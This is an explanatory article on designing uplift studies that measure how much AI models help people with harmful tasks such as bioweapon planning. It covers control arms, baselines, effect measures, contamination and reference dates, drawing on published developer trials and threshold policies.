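# Choosing baselines and time horizons for measuring how much AI helps people do harmful tasks

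## What an uplift study measures

An uplift study is an experiment that measures how much better people perform a task with an AI system than without it. Researchers have run such experiments in programming, legal work and customer service. In AI safety, the tasks stand in for harmful ones that a large language model (the kind of AI behind chatbots) might help somebody do, such as building a biological weapon or breaking into a computer network. Uplift is the change in performance that access to AI causes, relative to a stated comparison. It can be zero or negative, which is one reason *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), a proposed set of standards for these experiments, prefers the neutral term "treatment effect".

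Measured uplift depends heavily on the comparison. Suppose 30% of novices complete a difficult task with a new AI model, 10% with only the internet, and 25% with last year's model, while experts working without AI succeed 60% of the time. One newspaper could correctly report a threefold uplift (30 against 10), another a 1.2-fold uplift (30 against 25), and a third that the model brings novices to half the experts' success rate (30 against 60).

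Developers want to measure uplift because their safety policies refer to it. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets its "High" threshold for biology at a model that gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating known threats, relative to the tools available in 2021. Counterfactual assistance is help that the novices would otherwise have lacked. OpenAI must have safeguards against misuse in place before it releases a model past that threshold. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 describes a similar threshold, CB-1, for models that can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use known weapons. Both thresholds depend on what people can do with and without the model, so an experiment on people is the most direct way to check whether a model meets them.

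OpenAI's cyber thresholds differ in that they concern attacks a model can automate, and much of that can be assessed by testing the model alone. In 2026 OpenAI announced that it could not rule out "Critical" cyber capabilities, the level above High, citing test results and expert assessments. In cyber, uplift studies matter mainly when a person still directs the attack.

Governments have their own interest. The EU's AI Act requires evaluations of the most advanced models, and laws in California and New York require developers to report safety evaluations publicly, as Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, point out. (An RCT is a randomised controlled trial, the usual design for an uplift study.)

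### Benchmarks and red-teaming

Most testing of AI models does not include an uplift study. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks that the AI attempts alone. On the Virology Capabilities Test, a benchmark of virology questions that include images, Mythos 5.1 scored 0.58, while human experts had averaged 0.221. That score is strong evidence about the model's knowledge, but it doesn't show whether a novice would know what to ask, notice a wrong answer, or manage the physical work.

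The largest public laboratory trial of this kind found a wide gap between models' benchmark scores and how much they helped novices. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave 77 people with little laboratory experience the leading models of mid-2025, chosen for their benchmark scores, and gave 76 others only the internet. In the AI group, 5.2% completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6% in the internet group. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) reports, from the participants' transcripts, that the models often gave wrong advice, and that 2026 models give more accurate advice. The gap may well have narrowed since the trial, but benchmark scores can't show how large it is now.

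People using a model can score lower than the model does alone. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) found that AI systems working alone often did better on written biology tasks than novices working with them.

In red-teaming, experts probe a model for dangerous abilities and judge what they find. Anthropic asked specialists to rate the uplift from Mythos 5.1 on a scale from 0 to 4. The biologists' median was 2, indicating that the model saves an expert meaningful time. Two of the three chemists thought the model comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, and the third rated its uplift 0. Experts who choose what to probe can find a danger that a standardised task would miss. But nobody in a red-teaming exercise does the same work without the model, so an uplift rating is an expert's guess rather than a measurement.

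It isn't clear that people are good at judging how much AI helps them. In another Anthropic exercise, in which biologists planned a defence against an engineered crop disease, seven of nine participants judged the task impossible without the model, and they may have been right. Between the second and eighth weeks of the laboratory trial, however, the internet group became more convinced that AI would have helped them, while the group that had AI became less convinced that it was helping.

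### The outcome nobody sees

Take a single novice facing the task in the invented example. With the AI she would either succeed or fail, and the same goes for her without it. Statisticians call these her potential outcomes. Write Y(1) for her result with AI and Y(0) for her result without, each equal to 1 for success and 0 for failure. The effect of the AI on her is then

Y(1) − Y(0).

Researchers can never calculate this, because they see only one of the two terms. Letting her try twice does not solve the problem, since she brings what she learned on the first attempt to the second.

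Random assignment lets researchers estimate the average effect over many people. If a lottery decides who gets the AI, then talent, diligence and prior knowledge don't affect which group a person lands in. Apart from the luck of the draw, the two groups would have had the same success rate under the same conditions. The internet group's 10% success rate therefore estimates how the AI group would have done without AI. Since the AI group's rate was 30%, the estimated average effect is 30% − 10%, or 20 percentage points.

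Without random assignment, the difference between the groups' results is weak evidence of uplift. If participants choose their own group, the more motivated and technically skilled may choose the AI, and their skill would look like uplift. Comparing participants before and after they use the AI also fails, because novices who spend eight weeks in a laboratory get better at laboratory work whatever software they use.

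The average effect doesn't show how many people the AI helped and how many it hindered. A net gain of 20 points could mean that, out of every hundred people, the AI turned 20 failures into successes and caused no one to fail. It could also mean that 30 people succeeded only because of the AI, while 10 who would have managed alone followed its bad advice and failed. The trial's results would be the same in both cases. Someone worried about misuse might care more about the number of people helped than about the average, but a simple two-group trial can only show that this number is between 20 and 30.

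A randomized study measures the effect of *offering* people AI, whether or not they use it or finish the study. Hong and colleagues counted all 153 participants in their main analysis and treated the 25 who left or missed too many sessions as failures. On the cell culture task, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, against 55.3% of the internet group, a difference that was not statistically significant. Among those who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions, the figures were 79.7% and 62.5%, and the difference was significant. This larger gap is less reliable evidence of AI's effect. People decide after assignment whether to keep attending, perhaps partly because of how the work is going, so random assignment no longer ensures that the remaining groups are alike. Contamination, or AI use by people assigned to go without it, also weakens the comparison, usually by bringing the two success rates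 closer together.

### Percentage points, ratios and odds

There are three common ways to compare two success rates. The difference is one rate minus the other, in percentage points. The risk ratio is the rate with AI divided by the rate in the control arm, the group without the AI under test. The term "risk" comes from medicine, where the outcome is usually something bad. The odds ratio divides the odds instead of the rates, where the odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. In the example, the rates are 30% and 10%, so the odds are 0.30/0.70 = 0.43 and 0.10/0.90 = 0.11, and the odds ratio is about 3.9.

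Holding the risk ratio at 3 shows how far the measures can drift apart:

| Control arm | With AI | Difference | Risk ratio | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 90% | 60 points | 3.0 | 21.0 |
| 10% | 30% | 20 points | 3.0 | 3.9 |
| 1% | 3% | 2 points | 3.0 | 3.1 |
| 0.1% | 0.3% | 0.2 points | 3.0 | 3.0 |

When success is rare, the odds ratio is nearly the same as the risk ratio. When success is common, the odds ratio is much larger, and a reader who takes it to mean "times as likely" will greatly overestimate the uplift. The cell culture result above, for example, has a risk ratio of 1.25 but an odds ratio of about 1.8. Studies still report odds ratios because many standard statistical models produce them.

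The control arm's success rate limits how large a risk ratio can be. If 55% of the control arm succeeds, the ratio can't exceed about 1.8 even if AI makes success certain, whereas a control rate of 10% allows a ratio of up to 10. Ratios from easy and hard tasks are therefore not directly comparable. A ratio is also hard to interpret without its underlying rates. Zhang's headline result is that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet, which could mean a rise from 5% to 21% or from 20% to 83%.

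For estimating harm, the difference in success rates with and without AI is usually a better starting point than the ratio, because multiplying the difference by the number of people who might try gives the number of extra successes. Among 1,000 would-be attackers, a rise from 10% to 30% means 200 more successes, and a rise from 0.1% to 0.3% means two. If the weapon could kill thousands, even two more successes may be enough to worry about.

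The risk ratio is also unstable when few people succeed. In the laboratory trial, four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the control group (6.6%) succeeded, a risk ratio of 0.79. Two more successes in the AI group would have raised it to 1.18. The 95% confidence interval ran from 0.24 to 2.62, which is compatible with AI cutting the success rate by three-quarters or more than doubling it. The trial had low statistical power, so it was unlikely to detect a real effect of moderate size.

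### Control arms and baselines

Paskov and colleagues distinguish between two things that are often both called a "baseline". A control arm is a group inside the experiment whose members do the same task, under the same rules and with the same graders, and lack only the AI under test. A baseline is a reference point from outside the randomised comparison that helps people judge how large a result is.

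In the example, the internet-only 10% comes from a control arm, so the threefold uplift is an effect of the AI. The experts' 60% is a baseline. Nobody was randomly assigned to be an expert, so the gap between 30% and 60% is not the effect of anything in the trial. The 25% could be either. If the researchers randomly gave some of their novices last year's model, those novices are a second control arm and the 1.2-fold uplift is also causal. If they took the figure from last year's trial, it is a baseline, and different volunteers or stricter grading could account for the whole five-point difference.

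Anthropic tested Claude Mythos Preview, a 2026 model, by having PhD-level biologists write a plan for a demanding virology task. Graders counted critical failures out of a possible 18. Participants with Mythos Preview averaged 4.3, significantly better than an internet-only control group of six, while those with the earlier Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 6.6. In an earlier trial, participants with the still older Opus 4.5 averaged 5.6, which appears better than the result for its successor. But they had four days to fit in their 16 hours of work, while the others had three, and with about ten people using each model, chance could explain the rest of the difference. Anthropic's threshold for a notable result was fewer than 1.8 failures. Mythos Preview users did better than the control group and the users of older models, but they still averaged more than twice as many critical failures as that threshold.

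The right reference point depends on what somebody wants to know:

- To learn what AI has added to the tools people had before it, compare with the 10%. OpenAI's threshold, with its 2021 tools, is of this kind, and Anthropic measured uplift for Mythos Preview against the tools of 2023.
- To learn what releasing this particular model adds when everyone already has last year's, compare with the 25%.
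- To learn whether expertise still stands in a novice's way, compare with the 60%. By this measure the AI closed two-fifths of the gap between internet-only novices and experts (20 points of 50). Zhang had expert scores for four sets of tasks, and on three of them novices with AI beat experts who had only the internet.

Comparing each model only with its predecessor can hide a large total increase in uplift, because each release may look like a modest step. A practitioner whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed called this the "boiling frog" problem. If novices succeed 30% of the time with the new model, and each of the next four releases brings a 1.2-fold uplift, they will then succeed 62% of the time, more often than the experts.

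### Two kinds of horizon

A success rate also depends on the evaluation horizon, which is how long participants get and how much of a real project the task covers. Hong and colleagues ran 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks, with hands-on laboratory work. Zhang's participants worked only on a computer and had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks. If the novices in the example had two months instead of two days, both the 30% and the 10% would probably rise, but not necessarily in proportion.

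An AI system's time horizon is the length of task, measured in human expert working time, that the system completes at a set success rate, often 50%. An AI with a four-hour horizon at 50% finishes half of the tasks that take an expert four hours, and may take only minutes to do so. This is a different quantity from the length of a trial. Giving novices more time in a trial doesn't change the AI's horizon, which describes the AI working alone, and a 16-hour trial doesn't show that the AI can do 16 hours of expert work.

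### The people no trial can recruit

The 30% figure describes volunteers rather than the people developers fear, who fall roughly into three groups. Lone novices with a basic technical education are the concern behind OpenAI's High threshold and Anthropic's CB-1. Trained individuals already have much of the skill. Anthropic said in September 2026 that it had blocked scientists who used Claude in ways that could support biological weapons development, according to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons development*. Funded teams have money and expert members, and might use AI in place of a world-leading specialist they cannot hire. In June 2026 Anthropic judged that its Mythos 5 model, without safeguards, could significantly help such teams.

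Researchers cannot enrol real attackers, so trials use stand-ins. A person planning an attack will not volunteer, a state-backed team will not let outsiders watch it work, and giving either one an unrestricted model would be irresponsible. In the laboratory trial, 81% of participants were undergraduates, and Anthropic's biologists had doctoral-level training but no background in weapons. As Paskov and colleagues note, such people differ from attackers in motive, incentives and constraints. These differences may affect the results in opposite directions. A determined attacker might persist for a year where a student stops after eight weeks, but might also have to work in secret, with poor equipment and nobody to ask.

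## What the comparison group is allowed to use

Whoever the volunteers are, researchers have to decide what the ones without the new model may use instead. In the invented example, 30% of novices succeed with the new model. Adding four more control arms, with equally invented success rates, shows how far this choice can move the result:

| The control arm may use | Control arm succeeds | Uplift from the new model | Risk ratio | Decision it informs |
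|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory only | 2% | 28 points | 15 | Hardly any |
| Internet without AI | 10% | 20 points | 3.0 | Whether AI has made the task easy enough to need safeguards |
| Ordinary internet, with AI search summaries | 15% | 15 points | 2.0 | What a chatbot adds to everyday searching |
| A freely downloadable model | 20% | 10 points | 1.5 | How much restricting the new model would achieve |
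| The developer's previous model | 25% | 5 points | 1.2 | Whether the previous model's safeguards will still do |
| A human specialist | 40% | −10 points | 0.75 | Whether the model can replace a scarce expert |

Paskov and colleagues interviewed 16 practitioners in July and August 2025 and found that their studies differed widely in what the control arm could use. Some allowed basic internet search, while others provided different software or access to human experts. One interviewee recalled that programmers already had autocomplete before AI coding assistants arrived, so a measured effect is "always relative to something". The interviewees wanted researchers to state which earlier tool or way of working the AI displaces, and to pick the control arm that matches the decision at hand. Only one of the 16 worked at an AI company, so the interviews are a better guide to academic practice than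 to how developers choose.

If the comparison group has to work from memory, AI looks very helpful, because the fifteenfold ratio includes all the help a textbook would have provided. Attackers can use textbooks, so this comparison has little bearing on safety.

Access to the ordinary internet is closest to how people now live, but it makes a small uplift hard to interpret. The new model may not be much use, or the control group may have got most of the same help from the AI summaries at the top of the search page. The search company may also change those summaries halfway through the trial. Paskov's interviewees had the same worry about the tested model, and one had seen a model begin to refuse more requests with no change of name.

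### Downloadable models and human specialists

Anyone can copy a downloadable model and run it on their own computer. Its developer can't take it back, and users can remove its safeguards. A new model's marginal risk is the extra risk from releasing it when such models are already available. With the rates in the table, 200 of every 1,000 would-be attackers would succeed using the downloadable model, and 300 using the new one. Keeping the new model from all of them would prevent 100 successes, even though the new model's uplift over the internet alone is 200 successes.

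This control arm can bias the result in either direction. If the researchers install the downloadable model, remove its safeguards and tune it, the novices get a tool they might never have got working alone, and the new model's marginal uplift looks too small. If the novices have to find and set up a model themselves, some will choose a bad one, and the uplift will look larger than it would be for a patient attacker. The comparison also goes out of date when someone publishes a better downloadable model, which Paskov's interviewees gave as one reason reference points shift.

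A human specialist is the natural comparison for CB-2, the higher of Anthropic's two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic says CB-2 concerns work that "would otherwise require recruiting one of a small number of world-leading specialists". But the specialist in a trial is a paid adviser who knows the exercise is harmless. A specialist approached by a real attacker might refuse to help, or might call the police. In the table, novices with the new model score 10 points lower than novices with a specialist, but an attacker who can't recruit a specialist still gains 20 points from the model.

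### Keeping AI out

The internet-only control was the simplest arm to run a few years ago, but it has become harder because AI is now built into many ordinary tools. Researchers have to block chatbots and the AI features in browsers, word processors and coding tools, and remove AI summaries from search results. Participants may read forums but not post on them, because a reply could come from a chatbot or from a person acting as an adviser. They may not ask friends for the same reason. Some of the remaining web pages will still contain text that an AI wrote.

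Few people still work like that, so it is unclear what the control arm represents. Somebody who has relied on chatbots for three years may be worse at finding things with a search engine than a similar person was in 2021. Paskov and colleagues also point out that researchers usually can't hide from participants which group they are in, so part of a measured effect may come from what people expect of AI. A control arm of frustrated, out-of-practice searchers would do worse than people who had never had AI, which would make uplift look too large.

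Contamination usually biases the result in the opposite direction. One of Paskov's interviewees contrasted AI studies with drug trials, where patients in the control arm probably can't get the drug. Control participants in an uplift study can open a free chatbot on their phones.

Suppose a share *c* of the control arm secretly uses AI, and that it helps them as much as it helps the AI group. In the example, where the true uplift is 20 points, the control arm's success rate becomes

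10% + *c* × 20 points,

and the measured uplift becomes

(1 − *c*) × 20 points.

If a quarter of the control arm cheats, its success rate rises from 10% to 15%. Measured uplift falls to 15 points, and the risk ratio drops from 3 to 2. These results match the table's figures for the ordinary internet, so the researchers have in effect run a different trial from the one they planned. If half the control arm cheats, the uplift is 10 points and the ratio is 1.5.

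If participants in the control arm break the rules by using an AI about as good as the one being tested, their cheating biases the measured effect towards zero. If they use a better public model, enough cheating could make a model that helps participants appear to hinder them.

Researchers who know how many people cheated can partly correct for the cheating. Dividing the measured 15 points by the 75% who kept to the rules gives the original 20. Strictly, this estimates the effect on the sort of people who keep to the rules, and it needs an accurate count. If only half of the cheats admit it, the researchers will divide by 87.5% and get about 17 points.

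Excluding the cheats' results, as some of Paskov's interviewees proposed, can introduce a new error, because people who cheat may differ from the rest. Suppose the AI arm succeeds 30% of the time, and the cheats are the most determined quarter of the control arm, who would have succeeded 16% of the time without AI, compared with 8% for the others. The whole control arm would have averaged 10%, giving a risk ratio of 3, but excluding the cheats lowers the control rate to 8% and raises the ratio to 3.75. If the cheats are instead the quarter who were struggling, with a 4% chance of success compared with 12% for the others, excluding them lowers the ratio to 2.5. Researchers seldom know which case applies, so it is safer to report the result for everyone as assigned, with the corrected figure beside it.

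Keeping AI help from reaching the control group is better than either correction. Paskov's interviewees suggested lending participants locked-down laptops, blocking AI sites on the network, and monitoring what control participants do. They also suggested scheduling the two groups at different times or recruiting them in different places, so that participants with AI don't pass on its answers to the control group. To detect any cheating that still happens, researchers can ask about AI use in an exit survey and promise not to penalize participants who admit to it.

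Keeping the control group from using AI is harder in longer, more realistic studies, which give participants the most chances to cheat. Researchers can supervise a room for two days, but they can't follow people home for two months. A cash prize for success makes volunteers try harder, as a real attacker would, but it also gives the control group a reason to use a chatbot.

### Anthropic's trials with trained biologists

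Few developers have published trials with a control arm. Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) covered seven developers and listed such a trial only for Anthropic. It was a two-day exercise in planning the acquisition of a bioweapon. Anthropic has also repeated its virology planning trial, in which graders count critical failures out of 18, with several successive models, so readers can compare the control arms with one another.

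The consulting firm Deloitte designed the task and the marking scheme, which also yields a score between 0 and 1. Any one critical failure would probably make the whole plan unworkable. In November 2025 Anthropic published scores for three models, along with the ratio of each to the score of its own internet-only control. Dividing one by the other gives the control arm's score:

| Model | Mean score with the model | Ratio to control | Implied control score |
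|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 0.403 | 1.32 | 0.31 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 0.498 | 1.82 | 0.27 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.668 | 1.97 | 0.34 |

None of the control groups had AI, but the one in the Opus 4.5 trial scored 24% higher than the one in the Opus 4 trial. That gap is as large as the improvement from Sonnet 3.7 to Opus 4. Anthropic attributes it to participants having four days in the Opus 4.5 trial and two in the Opus 4 trial.

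The choice of control arm mattered because Anthropic had decided in advance to treat a ratio above 2, or fewer than 4.5 critical failures, as an important signal. Opus 4.5 users averaged 5.8 critical failures, and their ratio of 1.97 fell just short. The same plans would have had a ratio of 2.4 against the older control. Anthropic was right to use the control that had the same four days, but ten model users and eleven controls are too few to reliably distinguish a ratio of 1.97 from one of 2.

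In February 2026 Anthropic reported a score of 0.52 for users of the next model, Opus 4.6. The same document lists slightly different results for Opus 4.5 than before, with a score of 0.61 and 5.6 critical failures. Opus 4.6 looks worse than Opus 4.5 whichever Opus 4.5 score is used, though its users had one day less.

A second trial in the same document shows more clearly why an internet-only arm is worth keeping. Anthropic divided 20 molecular biologists with PhDs between a group with AI and an internet-only group, and gave them up to 20 hours over three days to design new biological workflows. The AI group scored about twice as high as the control arm. Between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 there was no significant difference. Someone who saw only the comparison between models would conclude that nothing had happened, when both models were roughly doubling people's scores. (The graders still didn't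 broadly judge any single plan highly creative or likely to succeed.)

Anthropic also changed what counts as a notable result in the virology trial. After consulting experts, it lowered the threshold from 4.5 critical failures to 1.8, arguing that the stricter figure better reflects the obstacles to carrying out a complex plan in a real laboratory. This is reasonable because even one critical failure is probably enough to make the plan fail. But as a result, Mythos Preview, whose users later averaged 4.3 failures, missed a threshold it would have met a few months earlier. The new threshold also doesn't involve a comparison with the control arm, so meeting it would show that people with AI can produce a workable plan, but not how much the AI contributed.

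The control arms have been getting smaller. In the Opus 4.5 trial, eleven people worked without AI. When Anthropic tested Mythos Preview, six people had only the internet and twelve had the model. For Mythos 5, Anthropic compared seven chemists who had the model with three who had only the internet, and reported significant uplift. It described no control arm for the five teams that worked on a biological scenario.

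In another Mythos 5 exercise, on defending crops against an engineered disease, teams using AI produced plans in 16 hours. Graders estimated that the same plans would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI, with an average of 72.5. That average would mean a speed-up of about 36 times. But nobody did the work without AI, so the comparison relies on the graders' guesses instead of a control group, and the spread of those guesses alone puts the speed-up anywhere between 20 and 48 times.

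Anthropic describes no internet-only group for Mythos 5.1, and says that it may omit uplift trials for models that "do not push the frontier". One defence is that Anthropic already treats these models as past its lower threshold, CB-1, so another comparison with the plain internet would not change which safeguards apply. An internet-only group also wouldn't show whether a model can stand in for a world-leading specialist, which is the question that remains open. But the expert judgements that replace the trials come from few people. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment, agrees with Anthropic that the model probably falls short of CB-2, but objects that the human evaluations may have involved fewer than ten experts and that no third party appears to have checked the conclusion.

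### The boiling frog

Small steps from one model to the next, the "boiling frog" problem, can carry a developer past its own threshold unnoticed. Suppose novices succeed 10% of the time with only the internet, and a developer releases five models, each 1.2 times better than the last:

10% → 12% → 14.4% → 17.3% → 20.7% → 24.9%.

By the fifth release, novices do about 2.5 times as well as the original control arm, since 1.2⁵ = 2.49. If the developer's policy calls for stronger safeguards once a model doubles the novices' success rate, the fourth release crosses that threshold. A team that tests each model only against its predecessor will measure a 1.2-fold improvement every time and never adopt the stronger safeguards.

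In practice the team would probably not even measure 1.2, because the first step adds two successes per hundred people, and a trial with ten or twenty participants has almost no chance of detecting that. The team would then report "no significant difference" five times in a row while the success rate more than doubled.

Anthropic ran into this problem when testing its models on a set of questions about creative biology. Opus 4.5 scored 0.524, 7% higher than the 0.488 scored by two earlier models. Anthropic called this a slight increase, but cautioned that comparing models in this way has a "frog-boiling effect" and declined to treat the result as strong evidence of safety. Opus 4.6 then scored 0.603, a further increase of 15%. Biologists with PhDs had scored 0.14 on a subset of the questions, so both models were already far above the human reference point, which matters more than the size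 of the latest increase.

Despite the warning, Anthropic still used earlier models as a comparison in one of its own tests. Ten biologists used Mythos Preview to plan a catastrophic scenario, and Anthropic's benchmark required, among other things, results distinguishable from those of earlier models. The graders judged the plans consistent with previous generations. They also found technical gaps in even the best plans, which is more reassuring because it doesn't depend on how good the previous generation was.

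Skipping trials for models that seem only modestly better carries the same danger, unless someone tracks how much the models have improved since the last full trial.

### A fixed or a moving reference

Safety frameworks partly address what the comparison group can use through their wording. OpenAI's biological threshold compares the model's help with "unlimited access to baseline of tools available in 2021", as quoted in AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*. ChatGPT came out after 2021, so this baseline includes search engines but no capable public chatbots. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) still relies on the same framework.

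OpenAI's threshold for AI that speeds up AI research refers to its researchers' "2024 baseline", but its cyber threshold refers to a model that removes "existing bottlenecks" and gives no year. People could therefore argue over whether a bottleneck that last year's model removed still counts. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, OpenAI also treats a capability as relevant only if it meets several criteria, including that the danger is novel. Whether a danger is novel also depends on the starting date.

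The two thresholds in Anthropic's system cards come from its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). The test in CB-1, whether a model can "significantly help", doesn't specify a baseline year. In the system cards, Anthropic measured Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview against the tools of 2023, the year it first published the policy. The corresponding passages for Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1 name no year.

The difference between OpenAI's 2021 baseline and Anthropic's 2023 baseline matters because the public had ChatGPT by 2023. An internet-only control group approximates the 2021 baseline reasonably well, apart from changes in people's habits since then. It is slightly too restricted for the 2023 baseline, so it will overstate uplift relative to that year, though probably not by much on hard biology. Neither company's wording exactly matches a short trial, since "unlimited access" to search engines could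 mean months of reading and the control groups described above had 16 or 20 hours.

The case against a fixed date is that withholding a new model can't bring back the risk level of that date. If an attacker can already download a model that gives a 20% chance of success, withholding the new one leaves that chance at 20% rather than returning it to the 10% of 2021. A developer that ignores this may spend heavily on safeguards that prevent very little. A fixed date also stops distinguishing between models once they have all passed the threshold. OpenAI treated its ChatGPT agent as High in biology, though it conceded in *ChatGPT agent* that it lacked "definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe harm. After a precautionary decision like that, a further comparison with 2021 would do little to inform later decisions.

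These reasons justify measuring marginal risk, but not letting it set the threshold. Suppose three developers each have a model that raises novices' success rate from 10% to 30%, and no downloadable model has similar ability. Each developer can correctly say that its own model adds nothing, because an attacker could use either of the other two. Yet together the models produce 200 extra successes per 1,000 attackers. Effective safeguards on all three would prevent those successes, but with a moving reference, no developer has a reason to add safeguards first.

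Anthropic has used this reasoning for Mythos 5. It acknowledged that a highly capable state could have a significant chance of accessing the model's biological abilities without safeguards, for example by stealing the model, but it did not judge this risk to be higher than for other models on the market. That may well be true, but every other developer could make the same claim.

The case for a moving reference is strongest for downloadable models, because no later agreement can recall them. Even then, the models already out are a weaker excuse for publishing another than they seem, because each new release permanently raises the level that the next developer can point to.

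How well people do with AI also changes over time. One of Paskov's interviewees complained that people confuse how well users do with a model today and how well they will do a few years after its release, when they have become better at using AI. A trial at launch measures only the first. The later improvement still counts as uplift if the baseline is fixed at a certain date, but it may never show up if the baseline keeps being updated, because by then everybody has the model and the control group uses it too.

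A fixed reference is therefore better for deciding whether a capability needs safeguards at all, with the comparison to existing models as a second figure for deciding how much a particular restriction would achieve. A single trial can supply both figures if it has three arms: the new model, the best model that attackers can already get, and the internet without AI. In the running example, those arms would give 30%, 20% and 10%. The reference date has to stay the same, because if a developer moves it forward whenever it revises its framework, the baseline still shifts over time, just in larger steps than a comparison to existing models would.

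## Whose performance is compared: novices, experts and AI alone

In the invented example, the experts' 60% success rate is a yardstick for judging the novices' 30%. Researchers can also use experts as participants, by giving some of them the AI and seeing whether they do better. Suppose a trial of that kind finds that experts with AI succeed 75% of the time:

| | Without AI | With AI | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
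| Novices | 10% | 30% | 20 points |
| Experts | 60% | 75% | 15 points |

The two uses are easy to confuse. Saying that AI brings novices to half the experts' success rate means comparing 30% with 60%, which doesn't show whether AI helps experts. To find that out, we have to compare 75% with 60%, and AI could help experts even if no novice could use the model. A trial that uses experts only as a benchmark for novices leaves out the 75%, which is the highest success rate in the table and perhaps the most worrying. Anthropic's trials with trained biologists measured the experts' row but not the novices'.

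### Novices against three yardsticks

Zhang's team used experts only as a point of comparison. The participants were 57 biology novices. Ten of them, mostly from the humanities and social sciences, spent two months on questions from six benchmarks, alternating between AI and the internet alone. The other 47 had technical backgrounds and could program. They usually did one longer task each, and the researchers randomly assigned them to work with or without AI. Of the eight sets of tasks in total, only the longest, a virology design exercise, allowed the full 13 hours, while four allowed an hour and a half per question.

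Novices with AI could use several leading models from mid-2025, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4, and could check one against another, as an attacker might. Accuracy rose from about 5% to a little over 17% with AI, which is a large effect of roughly 3.5 times. The paper's headline figure of 4.16 times as accurate (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87) is higher because it is an odds ratio.

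The results varied a lot between task sets. Scores run from 0 to 1:

| Novices with AI compared with | Task set | Comparison score | Novices with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internet-only novices | Virology Capabilities Test | 0.051 | 0.277 |
| Internet-only novices | Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 0.104 | 0.413 |
| Internet-only novices | "Fragment" coding task | 0.167 | 0.778 |
| Internet-only novices | Long virology design exercise | 0.582 | 0.534 |
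| Internet-only experts | Virology Capabilities Test | 0.222 | 0.277 |
| Internet-only experts | Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 0.310 | 0.413 |
| Internet-only experts | Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | 0.325 | 0.253 |
| AI alone | Human Pathogen Capabilities Test (average model) | 0.411 | 0.413 |
| AI alone | Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | 0.492 | 0.253 |
| AI alone | LAB-Bench | 0.605 | 0.422 |
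| AI alone | Humanity's Last Exam (best model) | 0.211 | 0.278 |

AI helped on every set except the long virology exercise, one of the eight. In that exercise, the researchers gave every participant the key scientific paper, so there was much less for an AI to find. Novices with AI also beat the experts on a fourth set, which the table leaves out.

The results for six of the eight question sets, about 200 questions in all, depend on the same ten people. A different ten might have used the AI much better or much worse, and asking the original ten more questions wouldn't have shown whether that was so.

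### When copying the AI would have worked better

A person with AI ought to do at least as well as the AI alone, because the person can always copy its answer. On that assumption, a human trial gives an upper bound on the danger, and if novices with the model fail, the model can't be much use to a novice.

The assumption failed in Zhang's study. On the molecular biology questions, novices with AI scored about half as high as AI alone. They may have chosen a weaker model, asked a poor question, or talked themselves out of a correct answer. They would have done better by pasting each question into the best model and copying the reply. For tasks that end in a written answer, the trial result is closer to a lower bound, and a developer should take the higher of the novice and AI-alone scores as the least that a user could achieve. The difference is probably larger with newer models. Mythos 5.1's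 score of 0.58 on the Virology Capabilities Test is more than twice what the novices scored with 2025 models.

There are two reasons not to push this too far. The best model is only obvious after somebody has marked the answers, and on the human pathogen questions the novices did as well as the average model. And nobody can copy an answer into a flask, so laboratory work still needs a trial with people. (In cyber the AI may be able to do the whole task itself.)

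Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from many fields, was the only set where people clearly seemed to improve on the AI's performance. This is weak evidence, because some participants found questions from it posted in full online. The set also had only 18 questions, so the gap between 0.278 and 0.211 is about one right answer.

### How an expert baseline goes wrong

The alarming claim that novices with AI beat experts depends on how hard the experts tried and how long they had. In Zhang's comparison, experts got 15 to 30 minutes per question, while novices got up to 90 minutes on the same kinds of question. Novices with AI kept improving during that time on the human pathogen set. With 90 minutes, experts might have closed the 5.5-point gap on the virology test. The researchers also collected the novices' answers after half an hour, and using those would make the comparison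 fairer.

In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a reporting standard for chemical and biological benchmarks, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) ask developers to report the number and specialties of the experts they tested, how they recruited and motivated them, how long the experts had and what tools they could use. Few benchmark reports give this much detail, at least outside biology. In an audit of 101 reports on benchmarks for models that interpret images, *HumanVQA* (2026) found that 49 gave a human baseline, and only one of those stated a time limit for the people who set it.

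A baseline from only a few experts is imprecise. If experts' scores have a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, an average of 60% from five experts has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 35% to 85%. Novices averaging 45% could be far below the true expert average or well above it. With 40 experts, the interval narrows to about 54% to 66%.

Biology is too broad for anyone to be an expert in all of it. A virologist answering questions about crop disease is an educated amateur, so averaging experts' scores across all topics gives a low baseline. A funded team would pass each question to whichever member knew the subject, so a better baseline for a team is the relevant specialist's score on each question. The ordinary average is fairer for a lone attacker with a doctorate, who has no such colleagues.

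Poor motivation also lowers the baseline. An expert on a flat fee has little reason to spend extra time checking an answer. McCaslin and colleagues compare this to testing a model without trying hard to get its best work, and warn that poorly motivated experts can make the model look more dangerous than it is. In their illustrative example, experts earn $200 an hour, with bonuses for high scores.

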